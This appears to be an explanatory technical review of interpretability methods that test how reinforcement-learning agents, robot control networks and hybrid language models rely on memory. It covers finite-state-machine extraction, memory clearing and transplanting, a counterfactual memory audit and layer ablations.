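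Greydanus and colleagues call these results preliminary, because the agent might be most sensitive to any disturbance at those moments. Shrinking the encoding of the current frame by 1% at the same moments would help settle this by showing whether sensitivity to memory rises more than sensitivity to the input.

A 1% change is also small enough to act almost like a gradient, so it would miss the memory of the sign-storing unit from the previous section. Shrinking that unit's state by 1% changes its next state by only about 0.0003.

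In the blurring experiment on Pong, the agent's scores while the ball was approaching depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent was exploiting the predictable movement of the ball and the opponent.

### Turning an agent into a finite-state machine

If an agent can play without watching the ball, it may be following a sequence of moves stored in its memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked for such strategies by converting recurrent agents into finite-state machines:

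1. Run the trained agent and record its memory vectors and its encodings of the screen.
2. Train one small network to compress the memory vectors into short codes and rebuild them, and another to do the same for the screen encodings. Each number in a code must be −1, 0 or 1, so the number of possible codes is finite.
3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that its memory and its view of the screen have to pass through the codes. If the agent now plays worse, train it to imitate the original.
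4. Run the new agent and list which memory code follows each combination of memory code and screen code.
5. Merge codes wherever this leaves the agent's actions unchanged.

The method was first tested on three artificial tasks with known answers. When the current observation was enough to choose the right action, the resulting machine had four states, and a given observation always led to the same state, regardless of what came before. When the observations were useless and the agent had to count steps, the machine had ten states and only one kind of observation. When the agent needed both the current observation and the step count, the machine had ten states and four kinds of observation in three of four attempts.

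The Atari agents fell into the same three groups. The smallest machine for Pong had three states, one for each action, and the current observation alone determined the next state, so the machine needed no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one kind of observation, so their actions did not depend on the screen. The Freeway agent moved up at every step.

Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing seemed to need both memory and observations. But the machines for Breakout scored at most 423, compared with the original agent's 773, and those for Space Invaders scored at most 1,430, compared with 1,820. They are therefore weaker evidence about the original agents for those two games.

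### Why the same Pong machine can seem to need only memory or only the screen

Danesh and colleagues repeated the conversion but examined the machines before any merging. One of their Pong machines had 383 states, and each state led to only one other, so the moves never depended on the screen. Merging reduced this machine to three states, all of which branched, meaning that the next state depended on the screen. A Boxing machine went from 1,274 states with no branches to 19 states that all branched.

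Both descriptions can be correct because a deterministic game unfolds the same way every time the agent makes the same moves. Take a game with four steps:

| Step | Screen | Correct move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Up |
| 2 | B | Up |
| 3 | C | Down |
| 4 | D | Up |

An agent could play perfectly either by counting steps and moving down at step 3, regardless of the screen, or by moving down whenever it sees screen C, regardless of the past. The recorded transitions don't distinguish these strategies, because they don't include screen C at step 1.

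The merging method that Koul and colleagues used is designed for lists with such gaps and can fill them in whatever way needs the fewest states. Here, if the screen always determines the next move, two states are enough, one for each move. The small machine therefore shows that the game can be played without memory, but not that the agent plays it that way. Showing the agent screen C at step 1 would reveal whether its move depended on the screen or on the count.

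Danesh and colleagues also tested whether the branches in their unmerged machines were necessary. At each branching state, they removed the least-used branch, sent the agent down the most-used one instead, and restored the branch if the score fell. One Space Invaders machine began with 102 branching states and one Ms. Pac-Man machine with 43. After pruning, the machines for all seven games had no branching states left, and no score had fallen.

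The result was the same for agents trained by a newer method, some of which played far better. In Seaquest, for example, those agents scored over 380,000, compared with 2,580 for the original agents.

Before pruning, though, the agents responded to the screen in most of these games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a map of what influenced one such choice highlighted places where the player's character and a ghost appeared. Removing the choice did not hurt the agent's performance, even though it looked strategic.

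As in the lunar landing task, observations mattered when the agents had to balance a pole from random starting positions. Two branching states survived pruning, and the choice at both depended mainly on how the pole was moving. In versions of the Atari games with random variation, the machines consisted largely of separate sequences for separate episodes, and the method gave no clear answer.

### Clearing, transplanting and blocking a summary

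Tasks that can't be solved without memory avoid this ambiguity. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, built an agent with two kinds of memory. A buffer holds up to 32 recent steps in full, and a summary of four vectors holds what the agent has kept from earlier steps. When the buffer is full, the agent writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then empties the buffer. The agent uses attention to read the buffer and the summary.

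They compared this agent with one of the same design that they trained without a lasting summary, resetting it every time the buffer emptied:

| Task | Measure | With summary | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden key and door, repeatedly | Doors reached in 500 steps | 29.1 | 2.0 |
| Count cards of four kinds | Accuracy | 0.989 | 0.680 |
| Reach three goals in a maze | Share of goals reached | 0.804 | 0.738 |
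| Recall a cue at the end of a corridor | Success rate | 1.000 | 0.514 |

These scores show that the summary helps an agent trained to use it, except perhaps in the maze, where the difference is smaller than the margin Wang and colleagues had chosen as meaningful. They then intervened on the summary in three ways to test whether the trained agent's decisions depend on the summary's contents.

The simplest intervention was to reset the summary to its starting value whenever the buffer emptied. This eliminated the benefit of having a summary in all four tasks.

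They also transplanted summaries between tasks. After receiving the summary from another room, the agent was far more likely than it otherwise would have been to start its next attempt by going to the cell where that room's key had been. In the counting task, it gave the counts implied by the transplanted summary until the next rewrite, then moved partly back towards the correct ones. Transplanting gives stronger evidence than clearing, because general damage to the network wouldn't send the agent to one particular wrong place. A false memory also harmed performance more than no memory did, since the agent reached fewer doors in the rest of the task after a transplant than after a single clearing.

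Blocking leaves the summary in place but stops the agent from reading it. Wang and colleagues subtracted a number $\beta$ from the attention scores of the four summary vectors before the softmax. An infinite $\beta$ brings their attention weights to zero. The agent's performance fell further as $\beta$ increased. With the summary fully blocked, the agent did about as badly at finding doors as the one trained without a summary, and worse at counting. Blocking the earlier steps in the buffer lowered performance about as much, so the agent needed both memories.

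The attention weights gave little sign of any of this. If the agent attended equally to the four summary vectors and every step in the buffer, the summary's share of attention would be 80% at the first step after a rewrite and 11% at the 32nd. The actual share also depended on the number of steps since the rewrite. The agent attended to the summary more than the version trained without one did, but the summary's share was only slightly higher when the information the agent needed was nowhere else.

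### What to compare a cleared memory with

On the counting task and in long maze runs, the agent performed much worse with its summary cleared than the agent trained without a summary, even though neither had any information from before the current buffer. The agent trained without a summary did better because it had to learn strategies that work without one, which the other agent never needed to do.

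The counting task shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent has seen 80 cards and must say how many were red. An agent trained without a summary can't remember the early cards, but it sees a timer and can guess about 20, a quarter of the total. An agent that normally adds recent cards to the count in its summary may treat a cleared summary as a count of zero and report only the few red cards in its buffer. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that an agent trained with a summary doesn't fall back on the other agent's strategy when the summary is cleared.

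The drop after clearing measures how much this network depends on its memory, while the gap between separately trained networks measures how much memory improves performance at the task. A researcher could greatly overestimate the value of memory from the drop alone, or wrongly conclude from the gap alone that a network doesn't depend on its memory.

Clearing an agent's memory can even improve its performance. Another agent in the study, called Memo, adds new summaries without deleting old ones. After 3,500 steps in the same maze, it reached 1.8 goals per 500 steps with its memory intact, but 22.2 when Wang and colleagues wiped its memory at the start of every attempt. Its memory strongly influenced its actions but made them worse. The agent with a fixed summary had a milder form of this problem. When the key and door moved during a run, it found the new door in 34% of layouts, while the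 agent trained without a summary found it in 72%.

How long the memory stays empty also matters. The robot networks that Zhang and colleagues studied keep storing observations after their memory is cleared, so it soon fills up again. The researchers warn that the performance of such a robot doesn't show what it would do from the current input alone.

### The Counterfactual Memory Audit

Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual Memory Audit tests whether a robot's memory leads it to the right action, not merely a different one. They take the robot through two histories that end in the same situation but call for different actions. They run the network once with each memory, using the same random numbers, and score each action against what both histories require.

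The audit has four levels. Sensitivity is the average difference between the two actions. Choice asks whether each action heads for the target that its own history requires:

$$F = \text{average of } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_0(A_0) + Y_1(A_1)\big]$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the actions taken with the memories of history 0 and history 1. $Y_0$ is 1 if an action heads for the target that history 0 requires, −1 if it heads for the other target, and 0 if its direction is unclear. $Y_1$ is defined the same way for history 1.

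Value measures physical progress. If $V_0$ and $V_1$ measure how far an action moves the block towards each target, then:

$$U = \text{average of } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V_0(A_0) - V_0(A_1) + V_1(A_1) - V_1(A_0)\big]$$

Reliability is the share of pairs in which the robot chooses correctly with both memories and with every set of random numbers.

One level isn't enough. Suppose, for example, that history 0 requires the left tray and history 1 the right. The robot moves the block 3 cm left with memory 0 and 1 cm left with memory 1. The actions differ, so the robot is sensitive to its memory. But it moves the block left both times, which is correct for history 0 and wrong for history 1, so $F = 0$. The value is still positive, at 2 cm, because memory 1 reduced the movement in the wrong direction.

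The main tests used a robot-control network called Mem-0. Put Back is the tray task from the first section. In Swap, it exchanges two identical blocks using a third tray, and the audit examines a point late in the task when it must choose an empty tray:

| Measure | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Share of correct choices | 0.729 | 0.5 |
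| Choice score $F$ | 0.529 | 0 |
| Value $U$ | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

Sensitivity was almost the same in both tasks, so it did not reveal the difference between them. In Swap, exchanging the memories changed the details of every movement but never the tray. Yet Mem-0 had succeeded in 20 of 20 ordinary trials in Put Back and 19 of 20 in Swap.

The reliability standard is demanding because each Put Back pair involves six decisions, three for each of two memories, each made with a different set of random numbers. A robot that made each decision correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, would be fully reliable on only about 47 of 64 pairs. Mem-0's failures were also concentrated at one of the four target positions. It was correct only 11.5% of the time when the block belonged there, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% for the other three positions.

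### Controls, complete runs and a physical robot

The robot might have responded to irrelevant differences between the histories, such as the route its arm had taken. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 48 pairs in which the arm made one of two detours. The share of correct choices was 0.753 with one detour and 0.757 with the other, a difference well within the margin they had set in advance. They tested only these two detours, which mirror each other.

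They also ran the audit on systems with known behaviour. A controller designed to act on the correct history got a perfect choice score on all 48 pairs. Using the same action for both memories made both the choice score and the value zero, which follows from the formulas.

An audit of one decision can miss an influence that appears later. Zhang and colleagues also replaced Mem-0's stored history in the middle of ordinary runs and let the robot continue. The robot succeeded in 47 of 48 runs when given a copy of its own history, so the replacement procedure did little harm by itself. When given a history with the opposite target, it failed in all 48 runs and went for the target in that history each time. The 48 runs came from only 12 pairs, so they aren't independent.

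When the replacement came early in the task, the robot's next movements favoured neither target in any run, even though its later choice matched the history it had been given. Testing only those first movements would have suggested that memory did not influence the choice.

Restoring one part of a damaged memory can show which part matters. Mem-0 stores a record called an anchor alongside its 30 most recent observations. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the whole memory during the Swap task, the robot succeeded in 6 of 36 runs, compared with 26 when the memory was left alone. Restoring only the original anchor raised this to 20, the same as rebuilding the entire memory. The memory had already refilled with recent observations by then, so rebuilding it helped only by restoring the anchor.

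The physical robot did much worse. Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for a two-armed robot and ran eight pairs of histories four times each. In Put Back, the robot chose the correct target in 6 of 32 runs, chose a wrong one in 6, and made no clear choice in 19. It completed the movement nine times, and five of those ended at the wrong target. No pair was correct in all four runs.

Random variation changed the robot's actions about nine times as much as exchanging its memory did. When Zhang and colleagues exchanged the memories but kept the random numbers the same, the robot's direction followed the memory in 3 of 16 comparisons, went the opposite way in 3 and didn't change in about 10. These runs give no good evidence that memory guided the robot. They also don't isolate memory as the cause of failure, since the robot usually didn't complete the movement.

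### Ablations in hybrid language models

Researchers often remove either the recurrent layers or the attention from a hybrid language model to see what the other can do. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) chose nine attention heads in the hybrid model Zamba2-7B that mattered for MMLU, a multiple-choice test answered with a letter, and stopped those heads from collecting information at the final token. They left all the recurrent layers intact.

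Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy stayed at 70% on tests that score the text of each answer, which don't require the model to find the matching letter. Bick and colleagues had picked the heads for their importance to MMLU, so a drop there was expected. It is more informative that the other scores held steady and that the recurrent layers couldn't do the lookup instead.

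Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from three hybrid models and found that the models could no longer retrieve anything from the text. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* provides evidence against this as a general rule. In the hybrids it tested, removing just the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy at looking up dictionary entries to 5% or less, with all the attention layers intact.

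However, accuracy returned to 100% when the experimenters replaced the first block of recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B with a linear function applied to each token separately. This function has no access to earlier tokens, so the damage came from losing the block's processing of each token's identity, not its memory. Removing a recurrent layer can therefore break a task that needs memory even if the task doesn't need that layer's memory. The block does more in ordinary text, where the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

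The choice of measure can also change the apparent answer. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed either all the recurrent parts or all the attention from two small hybrids. Both removals brought MMLU down to about the level of guessing, but their effects on perplexity were very different:

| Model | Intact | Without recurrent parts | Without attention |
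|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

The comparison is uneven for Qwen, which has 18 recurrent layers and only six attention layers. Falcon is a fairer test because each of its 36 blocks contains both kinds of component. Predicting ordinary text depended more on the recurrent components in Falcon too.

Borobia and colleagues also removed layers at random, a control that many ablation studies lack. Qwen's average score over five tests was 0.202 without its recurrent layers and 0.199 without 18 of its 24 layers chosen at random. The drop in score after removing the recurrent layers is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on recurrence in particular.

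Removing the six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, worse than most of the random removals of six layers. Four of the five random trials averaged 350. The fifth happened to remove the model's first layer and reached 204,370, which raised the average across all five to 41,154.

As with the agents' summaries, removing a part from a trained model is different from training without it. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), the proportion of attention layers in a hybrid mainly affects its recall and has comparatively little effect on how well it predicts text. Yet removing attention from the trained Qwen model multiplied its perplexity by 82. Much of that increase probably occurred because the other layers had adapted to attention, not because a language model needs it that much.

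### What interventions cannot show

Removing a component may not reveal that a network relies on it, because other parts may compensate. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, removing the recurrent block just before the attention layer that looks up the answer left Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at 100%. The lookup layer's attention to the correct entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later layers recovered the answer. Transplanting the block's output still switched the answer almost every time, as did transplanting its recurrent state. Smaller models lacked this backup, and the same removal cut accuracy to 13% in one and to zero in another.

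Transplanting one block at a time can also miss a function that several blocks share. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, no single transplanted block switched the answer, but transplanting several together switched it 98% of the time. Removing those blocks left accuracy at 100%. An experimenter may therefore have to test combinations of blocks, and a model with 16 recurrent blocks has 120 pairs and more than 65,000 combinations in all.

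Interventions can also put a network into a state it would never reach on its own, for example when a transplanted summary places the key in one corner and the buffer places it in another. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by building histories that fit the present equally well, but they could not exactly reproduce their 24 Swap pairs in ordinary runs. Their results show how the robot decides in those situations, but don't measure how often it encounters them.

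Finally, a result applies only to the tasks tested. Wang and colleagues found that shortening the summary from four vectors to one made no consistent difference to finding doors, so success on that task is weak evidence of how much the summary can hold. Borobia and colleagues found that removing attention from the middle third of Falcon reduced its score on school mathematics problems from 0.40 to zero, but its MMLU score only from 0.57 to 0.44. The mathematics score comes from only 50 problems, but the gap is large enough that researchers using only one of these tests would reach very different conclusions about the same layers depending on which test they used.
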